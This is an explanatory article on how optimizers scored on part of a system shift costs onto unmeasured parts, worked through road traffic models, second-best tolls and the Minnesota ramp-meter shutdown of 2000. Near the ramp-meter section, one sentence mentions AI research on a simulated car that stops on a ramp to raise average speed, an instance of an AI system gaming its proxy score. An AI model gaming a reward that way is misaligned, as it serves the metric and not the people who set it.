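# When optimizers shift costs onto unmeasured parts of a system they control

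## How traffic assignment works, and a network with one unmeasured road

Traffic engineers, and increasingly computer programs, adjust large systems to improve a score that seldom covers everything they affect. A motorway agency may record the speed of every vehicle on its own road but know little about the streets beside it. If the agency limits how many vehicles may enter, motorway traffic speeds up, but some of the delay it avoids may have moved to those streets. When does this happen, and when does it leave people worse off overall?

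An optimizer is any person, organisation or program that adjusts a system to improve a score. The quantity in the score is a proxy for what the designers care about, which for a road agency is presumably the total time everybody spends travelling. The roads, people or variables that enter the score form the measured part of the system, and the rest form the unmeasured part. Displacement occurs when a fall in cost in the measured part causes a rise in cost in the unmeasured part, whether the total rises or falls. Spillover is a broader term for any effect, good or bad, that an intervention has outside the part it targets.

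Road traffic is convenient for studying displacement because the theory is old and compact. *Transportation Network Analysis*, a graduate textbook (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), credits the economist Arthur Pigou with observing in 1920 that drivers who each pick their own best route do not in general minimize total delay. The modern form of the theory is traffic assignment, the last step in forecasting travel. Planners first estimate how many trips people will make, where they will go and by what mode of transport, then predict which roads those trips will use.

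### Travel times, conservation and Wardrop's two principles

Engineers divide a road network into links, which are stretches of road, and nodes, where links meet. Each link has a travel-time function t(x), which gives the minutes needed to drive along it when x vehicles want to use it during the period under study. The function rises with x because of congestion. The version most common in practice comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

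t = t₀ · (1 + 0.15 · (x/u)⁴)

Here t₀ is the time on an empty road and u is the road's practical capacity. The values 0.15 and 4 are defaults for planners who have not fitted the curve to local data. At capacity the trip takes 15 per cent longer than on an empty road, and at twice capacity it takes 3.4 times as long. The formula has no upper limit on x, and when x exceeds capacity, the extra minutes represent time in a queue.

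The second ingredient is conservation of vehicles. Every driver who travels from one place to another takes exactly one route, so the flows on all the routes between the two places add up to the number of trips. If that number is fixed, a vehicle that leaves one road must use another.

The model still needs a rule for how drivers choose routes. Their choices depend on travel times, which in turn depend on their choices. Planners forecasting the effect of a new road had usually guessed the speeds on it rather arbitrarily and sent every vehicle by the quickest route. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, pointed out that speed depends on flow, so the redistributed traffic changes the speeds the forecast assumed. The paper proposed two criteria for a consistent answer.

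Under the first criterion, journey times are equal on all the routes that drivers use, and no unused route would be quicker. This pattern is now called user equilibrium, and no single driver can save time by changing route. Under the second, now called the system optimum, the average journey time is as low as possible, and so is the total over all drivers. Wardrop thought the first criterion was likely to describe real traffic and the second was more efficient, though he acknowledged that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the road.

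User equilibrium follows from assuming that each driver wants the quickest route and knows the travel times. Boyles and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for commuters, who repeat the same trip daily, but poor for tourists near a national park. Even among commuters, some keep using a detour after the closed road reopens, apparently because switching back would save too little time to bother.

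### Ten units of drivers and two roads

Suppose that ten units of drivers (a unit might be a few hundred vehicles) travel from a suburb to a city in the morning peak. They can take a motorway or a local road. With x₁ units on the motorway and x₂ on the local road, the travel times in minutes are:

motorway: 10 + x₁
local road: 14 + 2·x₂

The local road is slower when empty, and each additional unit of drivers slows it twice as much as it would slow the motorway. Conservation requires that x₁ + x₂ = 10. If everybody took the motorway, the trip would take 20 minutes. The empty local road would take 14, so some drivers would switch. They stop switching when the two times are equal, so 10 + x₁ = 14 + 2·(10 − x₁), which gives x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 2. Every driver then travels for 18 minutes, and the total for the ten units is 180 minutes (strictly, 180 minutes times the number of vehicles in a unit).

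This is an equilibrium but not the system optimum, because drivers do not bear the delay they cause others. That delay is the external cost of a trip. It equals x · t′(x), the number of vehicles already on the road multiplied by the time that one more adds for each of them. On the motorway, an extra unit of traffic adds one minute for each of the eight units present, an external cost of 8. On the local road, it adds two minutes for each of two units, an external cost of 4. Both trips take their own drivers 18 minutes, but with the delay to others included, a motorway trip adds 26 minutes to total travel time and a local trip adds 22. Moving a few drivers from the motorway to the local road therefore lowers the total.

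It continues until the full costs are equal, when 10 + 2·x₁ = 14 + 4·x₂. The system optimum is x₁ = 7.33 and x₂ = 2.67, with a total of 178.7 minutes. The motorway now takes 17.3 minutes and the local road 19.3. Nobody would stay on the local road voluntarily, so the optimum does not come about by itself.

A saving of 1.3 minutes in 180 is small, and Wardrop also found only a modest gain in a hypothetical case with three routes. How large the gap can get depends on the shape of the travel-time functions. Boyles and colleagues prove that if all of them are straight lines, as here, total time at user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of total time at the system optimum, whatever the layout of the network. For quadratic functions the limit is about 1.63. There is no limit for functions that climb towards infinity as a road approaches capacity. Wardrop's own travel-time formula is one of these, so the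 small gap in his three-route case doesn't show that the gap will be small in other cases.

The gap is easier to see in the textbook's two-route example, which uses the Bureau of Public Roads curve. During one hour, 7,000 vehicles choose between a long route (20 minutes when empty, capacity 4,400) and a short one (10 minutes when empty, capacity 2,200). At equilibrium, 3,376 take the long route and 3,624 the short one, and both routes take 21 minutes. An extra driver would add about 4 minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time on the long route and about 44 minutes on the short one. At the system optimum, roughly 4,130 vehicles would use the long route, and the average trip would fall to about 19 minutes.

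### A motorway agency that measures only the motorway

Now suppose an agency controls access to the motorway in the ten-unit example, and its score is the average number of minutes per vehicle on the motorway. The score is 10 + x₁, so it improves by one minute for every unit of drivers the agency turns away. It keeps improving until the motorway is empty, where it reaches its best value of 10.

The local road becomes slower than the motorway, so the diverted drivers will return to the motorway unless something stops them, such as a quota, a closed entrance or a charge that drivers consider equivalent to the difference in travel time. The last column below gives that difference.

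| Units on the motorway | Minutes on the motorway (the score) | Minutes on the local road | Total minutes, all drivers | Difference between the roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 18 | 180 | 0 |
| 7.33 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 178.7 | 2 |
| 6.67 | 16.7 | 20.7 | 180 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 22 | 184 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 26 | 212 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 34 | 340 | 24 |

Every row below the first is a case of displacement, because drivers' combined travel time has fallen on the motorway and risen on the local road, but the effect on the total varies. Down to 7.33 units and slightly below, the motorway saves more time than the local road loses, which is a transfer with a net gain. At 6.67 units the total is back at 180. Motorway drivers together spend 32.9 minutes less than at the start and local-road drivers 32.9 minutes more, which is a pure transfer. Any further diversion is a transfer with a net loss.

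The effects are clearer when counted by person instead of by road. At x₁ = 6, the six units who stay on the motorway gain two minutes each, a total of 12. The two units already on the local road and the two the agency diverted there lose four minutes each, a total of 16. The score includes only the motorway group. Even at the system optimum, the original users of the local road lose 1.3 minutes each, so a net gain can still harm people outside the score. Whether to accept that harm is a question of fairness that cannot be settled by the total.

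The total is 178.67 + 3·(x₁ − 7.33)², so it is lowest at x₁ = 7.33 and rises with the square of the distance from that point. The score, however, improves at a constant rate as traffic leaves the motorway. An agency that diverts a little traffic may lower the total by accident, but if it keeps pursuing the score, it will eventually raise the total at an increasing rate and won't be able to detect the change from the score.

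How much diversion is harmless also depends on the roads. If the agency in the textbook's two-route example measured only the short, badly congested route, it could divert about 1,600 of the 3,624 vehicles there before total travel time returned to its starting level, because most of those drivers impose far more delay where they are than they would on the long route. But if it emptied the short route, all 7,000 vehicles would take the long one, and each trip would last 39 minutes instead of 21. AI researchers call the underlying fault scope misspecification, which means that the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, period or group.

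The total also depends on how the agency deters drivers. If it uses a queue at the motorway entrance, drivers lose time waiting. Holding the motorway at six units would require a six-minute wait, every driver would spend 22 minutes, and the total would be 220 instead of 184. A score that counts only time after the entrance would be the same in both cases.

Wardrop's paper contains a small real example of a proxy that omits part of the cost, though the missing part is a variable, distance, and not a road. Engineers had measured traffic before and after two one-way systems were introduced. In Slough, west of London, average speed rose by 10 per cent, but drivers had to take less direct routes, so the average distance rose by 21 per cent and journeys took 10 per cent longer. On Holland Road in London, speed rose by about 20 per cent and distance by 10 per cent, and journeys took 10 per cent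 less time. Both schemes raised speeds, but only the one on Holland Road saved time, and Wardrop advised engineers always to assess gains and losses in journey times.

The ten-unit example assumes constant conditions throughout the period, so the only way to relieve the motorway is to remove vehicles from it. Real drivers can also travel earlier or later. *The Economics of Urban Road Pricing*, a set of lecture slides by Verhoef, presents the economist William Vickrey's 1969 model of a single bottleneck, where a queue forms because too many drivers set out at about the same time. In this model, a toll that varies over the peak can eliminate the queue without any driver changing route or giving up a trip. Drivers leave home later and arrive at the same time as before. For Coenplein, a motorway junction near Amsterdam, Verhoef puts the gain from such a toll at about €20,000 per working day.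 In a more detailed model, in which vehicles follow one another realistically, the peak lengthened by 12 per cent and total cost fell by 40 per cent instead of 50. An improvement in a motorway's score is therefore not in itself evidence of displacement; one also has to know where, or when, the vehicles went.

### The right toll depends on the road without one

The standard economic remedy for congestion is to charge drivers for the external cost of their trips. Suppose drivers treat a toll as equivalent to extra minutes of travel. The toll does not count toward the total, because somebody else receives it. With tolls equivalent to 7.33 minutes on the motorway and 5.33 minutes on the local road, each driver would pay for exactly the delay he or she causes, and the drivers' own choices would produce the system optimum.

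In practice agencies can often charge on only one road. The right toll is then the difference between the external costs on the two roads. In the example this is 7.33 − 5.33 = 2 at the system optimum, and a motorway toll of 2 produces that optimum. If the agency instead keeps the rule and sets the toll equal to the motorway's own external cost, the toll is 6, six units use the motorway, and the total is 184 minutes, which is worse than the 180 minutes with no toll. That toll counts the delay a driver causes on the motorway but leaves out the delay the same driver causes after switching to the local road.

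If instead only the local road can carry a toll, the best toll is 5.33 − 7.33 = −2, a payment to drivers who use it. *Product Differentiation on Roads* (Verhoef and Small, 1999) notes in a review of earlier work that the best toll beside an untolled road is usually well below the ordinary toll and can be negative.

So far the number of trips has been constant. Usually some drivers will respond to a toll by staying at home or taking a train. Economists call the best toll under such a constraint second-best, because a distortion that the authority cannot remove, here the missing toll on the other road, persists elsewhere. Two economists, Lévy-Lambert and Marchand, analysed the two-road case in 1968, and Verhoef, Nijkamp and Rietveld (1996), in *Second-Best Congestion Pricing*, examined how its benefits vary with demand and cost conditions. In the notation of Verhoef (2006), in *Second-Best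 Road Pricing through Highway Franchising*, the toll is:

τ = N_T · c_T′ − N_U · c_U′ · [ −D′ / (c_U′ − D′) ]

The subscript T marks the tolled road and U the untolled one. N is the number of users on each road, and c′ is the amount by which one more user raises the cost of travel for each of the others. The first term, N_T · c_T′, is the external cost on the tolled road, and N_U · c_U′ is the same for the untolled road. The demand curve D gives the value of a trip to the last person who still chooses to travel. Its slope, D′, is negative because people make the most valuable trips first.

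The bracket is the share of deterred drivers who switch to the untolled road. It follows from the condition that the cost of a trip on that road equals its value to the last traveller, c_U = D. Suppose one unit of drivers leaves the tolled road and s units of them join the untolled one. The cost there rises by s · c_U′. The total number of trips falls by 1 − s, which raises the value of the last trip by (1 − s) · (−D′). The two changes must be equal, and solving for s gives the expression in the bracket. The whole formula is therefore the external cost that a deterred driver removes from the tolled road, minus the external cost that the diverted share adds to the untolled one.

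Two extreme cases help to check the formula. If the number of trips is fixed, D′ is infinitely steep, the share is 1, and the toll is the difference between the two external costs, as in the ten-unit example. If drivers abandon their trips as soon as the price rises, D′ is zero, nobody diverts, and the toll equals the motorway's own external cost. Most roads lie between these extremes. Suppose the value of the last trip in the example is 38 − 2·N minutes, where N is the total number of units travelling, so that ten units still travel when there is no toll. Half of the drivers deterred from the motorway then take the local road, and the second-best toll rises from 2 to 3.4. The simple rule gives 5.3, which is still too high but now better than no toll, because a smaller share of the drivers it deters switch to the local road.

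This result does not hold in every network with a diverted share of one half. *Second-Best Congestion Pricing and User Heterogeneity in Static Transportation Networks* (Kido and Masuda, 2010) analyzes a network with that share and two identical roads, on which the cost of a trip is ten times the flow. At the second-best solution, one more user of the tolled road adds 40.9 of delay there but draws half a user away from the free road, which reduces delay there by 27.3. The toll is the difference, 13.6. If both roads were tolled, each toll would be 37.5. The simple rule would set a toll of 30, which reduces the net benefit of travel from 500 to 495, whereas the second-best toll raises it to 511. The free road is as congestible as the tolled one and starts with as much traffic, so the half of the deterred drivers who move to it do more harm there than the toll of 30 does good.

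The same failure occurs in a richer model. Verhoef's slides report results for a four-lane highway in Dutch peak conditions, with a toll on only some lanes. When the toll equalled the external cost on the pay lanes alone, the outcome could be worse than with no toll.

A private road operator optimizes a different partial score, the revenue from its own road. In the ten-unit example it would set a toll of 12, which leaves four units on the motorway and a total of 212 minutes. Verhoef shows why the operator sets the toll too high. The public authority subtracts a term for congestion on the free road, while the operator adds a mark-up that reflects how unattractive the free road is. The operator gains when the free road gets worse, because drivers will then pay more to avoid it. Verhoef and Small found that private pricing in their model was almost always worse than no pricing, except where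 the private road was considerably faster when empty.

The ten-unit example assumes that all drivers value time equally, an assumption that can greatly change the estimated benefit of a toll. Verhoef and Small modelled a highway with one of its four lanes tolled, using a spread of values of time from a survey of Dutch commuters. The toll brought about 23 per cent of the benefit of tolling every road. When all drivers had the same value of time, it brought 2.5 per cent. The figures differ because a toll sorts drivers, so that those with most to gain from a fast trip take the fast lane and the delay falls on those who mind it less. Counting minutes alone can therefore overstate the harm from displacement. In the model, tolling most of the highway and leaving a small portion free was also about twice as beneficial as tolling only a small portion.

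To compute a second-best toll, an authority must know the traffic on the untolled road, how quickly that road slows down, and how many drivers would give up the trip. Verhoef and Small observe that the need for information seems to grow as the instrument becomes less perfect. The authority could look at each road separately if both were tolled, but with one toll it must measure a road it does not control. A motorway agency that collects data only from its own carriageway can distinguish a toll of 2 from a toll of 6 only by the better score that the toll of 6 gives.

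### An unmeasured road on the same trip

The local road in the example is a substitute road, one that drivers use instead of the controlled one. Many roads around a motorway are complement roads, which drivers use on the same trip as the motorway. If the two roads in the example lay end to end, everybody would take the motorway to the edge of the city and then the local road to the centre. With ten units travelling, the motorway would take 20 minutes and the local road 34, for a total of 54.

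If the agency persuades one unit to stay at home, the motorway's time falls to 19 minutes and the local road's to 32. The nine remaining units save three minutes each, and two of those minutes are saved on the local road, which the agency does not measure. The spillover is beneficial, and there is no displacement onto the local road.

The simple toll is therefore too low when the untolled road is a complement, rather than too high. Verhoef derives the second-best toll in this case as the sum of the external costs on both roads, N · (c_T′ + c_U′). Chu (2001) finds more generally that the second-best toll lies below the ordinary one when the two roads are substitutes and above it when they are complements. Suppose that the value of the last trip is 84 − 3·N minutes, which again makes ten units travel when there is no toll. The right toll is 20, which reduces traffic to 6.7 units. A toll equal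 to the motorway's external cost alone is only 8.6 and discourages too few trips. It still achieves about two thirds of the possible gain, whereas the same rule made matters worse when the other road was a substitute.

An agency scored on motorway minutes would keep cutting traffic past either figure, because both roads keep getting faster as traffic falls. It can therefore do harm in this layout too. Once fewer than 3.3 units travel, the net benefit of travel is lower than with no control, because the time saved is worth less than the trips people have given up. The burden has shifted to those people, and measurements of the two roads don't include them, so adding the local road to the score would not reveal the loss.

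Actual networks combine both relations. Verhoef and Small modeled two parallel roads that feed into a shared one, like two highways leading to the same city streets. They found that studies which omit the shared road overstate the benefits of a toll on one of the parallel roads, because drivers who switch to the free road still add to congestion farther on. For larger networks the formula becomes too long to interpret, and Verhoef (2000), in *Second-Best Congestion Pricing in General Networks*, finds the tolls numerically. His method calculates the best tolls for the current traffic flows, applies them, lets drivers settle into a new equilibrium, and repeats until the tolls stop changing. Whether a street is a substitute or a complement depends on the trips people make as well as the map, since a street beside a motorway entrance can be an alternative to the motorway for one driver and the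 start of a motorway trip for another.

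## The Twin Cities ramp meters: delay moved from the freeway to the entrance ramps

In the ten-unit example, the motorway could become faster only by carrying fewer vehicles. But near capacity, a real motorway (a freeway, in America) often carries less traffic when congested than when flowing freely, so an agency may get more vehicles through by holding some back. The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) has long done this with traffic signals on entrance ramps in the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and St Paul. In autumn 2000 it switched the signals off for eight weeks so evaluators could compare the delay the signals removed from the freeway with the delay they added on the ramps.

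### Why holding vehicles back can save time

A ramp meter is a signal that releases vehicles onto the freeway at a controlled rate, partly to break up groups that would otherwise merge together. MnDOT first tried metering on three ramps in 1969. Star Tribune's *Early adopter* (2019) quotes the department's newsletter from the time, which reported that drivers on the freeway would cooperate with a single merging car but were often hostile to a group.

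The meter is also meant to keep the flow towards a bottleneck just below its capacity, because once a queue forms, fewer vehicles get through per hour. This effect is called capacity drop. Brian Kary, MnDOT's director of traffic operations, told the Star Tribune that a lane carries 2,000 vehicles an hour when traffic is flowing and maybe 1,500 when it is stop-and-go.

Suppose 2,100 vehicles head for a one-lane bottleneck during the peak hour, 1,600 from farther up the freeway and 500 from the ramps, and arrivals then fall to 1,000 an hour. Without meters, traffic breaks down almost at once and the lane discharges only 1,500 vehicles an hour. By the end of the hour 600 vehicles are queueing, and the queue takes another 72 minutes to clear. If the meters release only 400 vehicles an hour, the lane keeps discharging 2,000 an hour. At the end of the hour 100 vehicles are waiting on the ramps,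 and that queue clears in six minutes.

| Control in the peak hour | Vehicles through the bottleneck | Delay on the freeway (vehicle-hours) | Delay on the ramps (vehicle-hours) | Longest ramp wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meters | 1,500 | 660 | 0 | none |
| Meters release 400 | 2,000 | 0 | 55 | 12 minutes |
| Meters release 200 | 1,800 | 0 | 206 | 36 minutes |

The 400-vehicle rate cuts total delay by more than 90 per cent but displaces all of the remaining delay onto ramp drivers. The stricter rate is wasteful, but an analyst could not tell this from freeway data alone, because the freeway has no delay in either case. Strict metering can also be worse than none. If a queue reduced the lane's capacity only to 1,900, going without meters would cause 122 vehicle-hours of delay, fewer than the 206 in the last row.

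*Ramp Metering and the Capacity of Active Freeway Bottlenecks* compares 27 Twin Cities bottlenecks over seven weeks with meters and seven without. With meters, the busy period before a queue formed lasted 73 per cent longer, and flows during it were 2 per cent higher. Zhang and Levinson (2010) found in *Ramp metering and freeway bottleneck capacity* that meters also raised the flow after a queue formed. Because the 2 per cent increase is small, much of the benefit probably comes from delaying the queue.

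### A control rule with no term for ramp queues

MnDOT added meters slowly in the 1970s and 1980s and much faster in the 1990s, when new lanes had become expensive and politically difficult to build. By 2000 it had about 430 meters on 210 miles of freeway. The rule that set their rates went by the name of ZONE. Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, explain how it worked. Engineers divided each freeway into zones that ended at a bottleneck, and the rule balanced the traffic entering a zone against the traffic leaving it:

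M + F = X + B + S − (A + U)

The left side is the traffic that meters control, M from local ramps and F from ramps that connect to other freeways. On the right, X is the traffic leaving by exits, B is the capacity of the bottleneck, and S is the spare room inside the zone. The rule subtracts the traffic that meters cannot control, A from upstream and U from unmetered ramps. A separate calculation produced a second rate from vehicle density, measured by detectors downstream of each ramp, and the meter applied the stricter of the two rates.

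The equation has no term for vehicles waiting at the meter, so as the region grew, ramp queues could lengthen without changing the rate at which the meters released traffic. Waits of 10 to 15 minutes were not uncommon at peak times, according to *Employment of the Traffic Management Lab for the Evaluation and Improvement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2007), which evaluates the rule that later replaced ZONE. David Levinson, then a transport researcher at the University of Minnesota, writes in Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* that waits at some ramps exceeded 20 minutes.

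Levinson writes that MnDOT's engineers did not consider ramp delay an important metric. They reasoned that if the freeway carried more vehicles at higher speeds, fewer people were using slower roads, so total delay must have fallen. This is correct for a single bottleneck with fixed demand, because each additional vehicle that gets through leaves one fewer in a queue. It is less reliable for a whole network, where a meter may hold back drivers at a time or place with no breakdown to prevent. The argument also does not account for which drivers wait. The engineer in charge of the meters told a Minneapolis newspaper in 1999 that drivers with no faster route might change jobs or houses. (Levinson was not a detached observer, because the state excluded the university's researchers from the later evaluation.) AI researchers have since studied a simplified version of the problem, in which a simulated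 car stops on a ramp to raise average speed.

### The shutdown of autumn 2000

In 1999 Dick Day, a state senator from outside the metered area, proposed switching off all the meters. MnDOT commissioned three university studies that did not require a shutdown, but in May 2000 the legislature insisted on a shutdown. Levinson reports that the engineers expected it to be catastrophic.

Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) is the official study. A team of consultants collected data for five weeks with the meters working, from 11 September to 15 October. MnDOT then set every meter to flashing yellow until 8 December. The team ignored the first week of the shutdown, to give drivers time to adjust, then collected another five weeks of data. Other traffic services, such as the response to breakdowns and crashes, continued as usual, so the comparison isolated the meters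 fairly well, apart from the change of season. Fieldwork concentrated on four freeway corridors and some of the streets parallel to them. The study counted directions and peak periods separately, which gave eight cases.

| Average of the eight cases, per peak period | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the freeway | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Minutes to drive the test stretch (about nine miles) | 10.8 | 13.2 |
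| Typical variation in that time (standard deviation, minutes) | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Minutes on the ramp | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Without meters, the freeway carried 9 per cent fewer vehicles, travel time on it rose by 22 per cent, and the variation in travel time rose by 91 per cent. In the ten-unit example, opening the entrance brings more drivers onto the freeway, so volume should have risen. Capacity drop can explain why speed and volume fell together. Drivers saved an average of 2.31 minutes each on the ramps.

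Peak-period crashes on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476. Crashes normally increase in late autumn, and the evaluators expected 377 based on the two previous years. They attributed the 26 per cent excess to the shutdown. Two years is little data for a seasonal correction, but the types of crash support the explanation, because side-swipes, which are typical of merging, tripled. Most of the excess crashes damaged only property, and injury crashes were about 3 per cent above the expected number.

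The evaluators could not fully account for the roughly 1,275 vehicles per peak period that disappeared from the average corridor. Some drivers travelled earlier or later. Bus use barely changed, and traffic on the observed parallel streets fell by an average of only 57 vehicles, although some changes were large. On Marshall Avenue, eastbound traffic rose by 40 per cent in the afternoon and westbound traffic fell by 40 per cent in the morning. The evaluators thought the remaining drivers had probably moved to other times or to unobserved streets.

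The benefit analysis left out parallel roads because, as MnDOT explains, the sampled ones showed no statistically significant change. If the missing drivers did use unobserved streets, the omission understates the benefit of metering, because turning the meters on would draw traffic off those streets. Metering would then relieve local roads as well as shift delay from the freeway to the ramps.

### A small net gain in time, and losses on half the corridors

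To find the net effect on travel time, Cambridge Systematics multiplied the average time change by the average number of vehicles. With meters, 14,442 freeway vehicles saved 2.45 minutes each, or 590 hours per peak period. On the ramps, 13,424 vehicles lost 2.31 minutes each, or 516 hours. Waiting on the ramps offset about seven eighths of the time saved on the freeway. The net gain was about 73 hours, or 18 seconds per freeway vehicle.

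The average also hides large differences between places. The next table repeats the calculation with the evaluation's figures for each of the eight cases.

| Freeway, direction and peak | Hours saved on the freeway | Hours lost on the ramps | Net hours saved by metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-494 northbound, afternoon | 256 | 424 | −168 |
| I-494 southbound, morning | 897 | 357 | +540 |
| I-35W northbound, morning | 144 | 389 | −245 |
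| I-94 eastbound, afternoon | 796 | 500 | +296 |
| I-94 westbound, morning | 791 | 453 | +338 |
| I-94 westbound, afternoon | 895 | 1,214 | −319 |
| I-35E northbound, afternoon | 112 | 157 | −45 |
| I-35E southbound, morning | 876 | 274 | +602 |

Metering improved the freeway in every case, but in half of them it added more time on the ramps than it saved on the freeway. The calculation is rough because it assumes each vehicle drives the whole test stretch and no farther. It does agree with telephone surveys, in which travellers in the I-35W corridor thought the shutdown had shortened their trips and those in the I-494 corridor thought it had lengthened them.

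The evaluators estimated that metering saved 25,121 hours of travel time a year across the whole region. This is about 100 hours per working day, much less than the net saving of about 1,000 hours in the eight cases together, so their extrapolation must have assigned net losses to much of the rest of the network. They valued the time saved at $0.25 million, out of a total annual benefit of $40 million.

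Most of the $40 million came from more predictable journeys ($25.4 million) and fewer crashes ($18.2 million). Lower emissions added $4.1 million, and higher fuel use subtracted $8 million. The ramp meters cost about $2.6 million a year, so the crash savings alone would justify them if that estimate is even roughly right.

The reliability estimate is harder to accept. Metering reduced the variation in freeway times by 1.90 minutes per vehicle and increased the variation in ramp times by 1.85. These changes nearly cancel, just as the changes in average travel time do, yet the estimated annual saving in unexpected delay is 2.6 million hours, about a hundred times the saving in ordinary travel time. Differences between corridors may explain part of the gap. The evaluators considered their estimate conservative because they valued an hour of unexpected delay no higher than an hour of ordinary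 travel time.

Some published figures also changed without explanation. The 2001 report put the extra fuel use from metering at 5.5 million gallons a year. Cambridge Systematics' follow-up, *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), lists the same item as 22,246 gallons and the increase in crashes as 24 per cent instead of 26, but the total benefit is still about $40 million.

### Long trips gained and short trips lost

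The wait at a ramp meter is the same however far the driver is going, but the time saved on the freeway grows with distance, so short trips are the most likely to lose time overall. Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, used data from the shutdown to compare trips on Trunk Highway 169, a freeway through the western suburbs. They found that metering helped drivers traveling more than three exits and delayed those traveling three or fewer.

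According to the official averages, metering saved about 0.27 minutes per mile, so a driver who waited 2.31 minutes had to travel about eight and a half miles to break even. On southbound I-35E in the morning, where the meters worked best, the break-even distance was under five miles. On northbound I-35W it was about 26 miles, which few local trips would reach.

According to the surveys, only 54 per cent of peak travellers in the test corridors routinely met a working meter. The others joined the freeway beyond the metered area, used a carpool bypass lane, or passed meters that were flashing yellow. Commuters from the outer suburbs could get a faster freeway without waiting at a ramp, while drivers who lived closer in had to wait. During the shutdown, those who lived farthest out were the most likely to report that traffic had become worse.

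Levinson and Zhang (2006) concluded in *Ramp Meters on Trial*, a later analysis of several freeways, that metering generally helped the freeway but might not shorten whole trips once ramp delay was included. The meters may also have affected who used the freeway at the busiest times. In *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, Zhang and Levinson (2002) found that without meters people moved long non-work trips out of the peak.

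A more efficient metering rule does not necessarily help every driver, because efficiency and equity conflict. Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh (2004) compared control rules in *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters* and found that the most efficient was also the least equitable. They proposed minimizing a weighted total of travel time, so that a minute spent waiting on the ramp could count more than a minute of driving.

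### The four-minute cap

When the shutdown ended, MnDOT left some meters off, limited the rest to four hours a day and ran them at faster rates than before while it designed a new rule. The 2002 follow-up evaluated this interim system. In September 2001, observers saw no queues at the meters they studied, and Cambridge Systematics recorded the average ramp delay as zero.

Freeway performance was worse than under the old rule. Compared with 2000, speeds were 5 to 10 per cent lower and traffic volume was 5 per cent lower. Crashes between January and July were 15 per cent more frequent than in the same months of the three previous years. This comparison has no control group, and the fieldwork ran from 10 to 28 September 2001, an unusual month for travel in the United States. Still, the changes were in the same direction as those during the shutdown. Support among drivers for removing the meters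 completely had fallen from 21 to 14 per cent, and 60 per cent wanted modifications.

The permanent replacement, Stratified Zone Metering, still aimed to maximize freeway flow, but within limits on waiting. Drivers were to wait no more than four minutes on a local ramp or two minutes on a ramp between freeways, and queues were not to reach back into nearby streets. Automated timing started on 30 per cent of the meters in the study area in March 2002, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002). MnDOT completed the change in 2003.

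In the one-lane example, the meters release 400 vehicles an hour while 500 arrive, so the wait reaches the four-minute cap after 20 minutes of the peak. The meters must then release vehicles as fast as they arrive, and the freeway breaks down. The cap spares ramp drivers a 12-minute wait, but total delay is 349 vehicle-hours, compared with 55 for metering without the cap and 660 for no metering.

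Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated this trade-off with traffic data from several days in 2000 on Highway 169 and I-94. The 2001 field results do not measure it, because the interim system had no ramp queues to cap. Compared with ZONE, the new rule greatly reduced ramp delays and queues but, as expected, did less well for the system as a whole. Compared with no meters, it improved freeway speeds and reduced stops, but total delay could rise or fall depending on the road and the pattern of demand. Liu and colleagues describe the effect as shifting ramp delay back to the mainline.

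To enforce a maximum wait, the controller must also know how many vehicles are on the ramp. Detectors at the two ends of a ramp miscount, so the estimated queue can differ from the real one. The controller lets waits exceed the limit when the estimate is too low and releases vehicles that the freeway cannot absorb when it is too high. Liu and colleagues sorted ramps by which detectors were unreliable, used a different estimation method for each group, and checked the results against video. In simulations summarized in LRRB's *Improving Minneapolis/St. Paul's Ramp Metering System for Smoother Traffic Flow* (2009), better estimates and settings cut total travel time by nearly 5 per cent without relaxing the four-minute limit. Poor measurement of the ramps therefore caused some of the extra travel time that engineers had attributed to the limit.

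On Highway 100, MnDOT later tested another rule, which identifies bottlenecks as they develop instead of relying on fixed zones. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Dynamic ramp metering strategies designed to actively counter developing bottlenecks* (2017) reports that vehicle delay was 48 per cent lower in autumn 2012 than a year earlier, and 17 per cent lower in spring 2013. The difference between the seasons is a reason not to rely on the larger figure. By 2019 the region had 461 meters, and the maximum wait was still four minutes.

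### Holding traffic outside a city centre

Engineers can apply the same principle to a whole district. Under perimeter control, or gating, traffic signals on the edge of a city centre limit how many vehicles enter, so that the streets inside do not become too congested for traffic to flow. Vehicles wait on the boundary roads, as they do on metered ramps.

The method depends on the macroscopic fundamental diagram, which plots the number of vehicles in a district against the rate at which they complete their trips. With few vehicles, each additional one raises the rate. Beyond some critical number, queues block junctions and the rate falls, in principle to zero at gridlock. Geroliminis and Daganzo (2008), in *Existence of Urban-Scale Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams*, tested the idea in Yokohama with data from street detectors and taxis. Readings from single detectors were widely scattered,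 but the average over the district followed a clear curve. The curve is less dependable when congestion is concentrated in one part of the district.

In a hypothetical centre, drivers complete the most trips, 6,000 an hour, when 2,000 vehicles are inside. Each vehicle above 2,000 lowers that rate by one trip an hour. For one hour, vehicles try to enter at a rate of 6,600 an hour, and then arrivals fall to 3,000 an hour. If entry is not controlled, the number inside grows faster and faster, because each vehicle that cannot leave makes it harder for others to leave. By the end of the hour, the centre holds 1,031 vehicles too many and drivers complete fewer than 5,000 trips an hour. If entry is controlled, the number inside stays at 2,000 and the queue outside reaches 600. Controlling entry cuts total delay from about 663 vehicle-hours to 360.

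In this example 600 vehicles are held up instead of 1,031, so control shortens the queues as well as moving them. The gates may not even lengthen the queues on the boundary roads, because without control, congestion in the centre eventually spreads back along the roads leading into it and drivers queue there anyway. In *Queuing under Perimeter Control*, Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues (2016) found in a traffic simulation that queues could be shorter overall with control than without.

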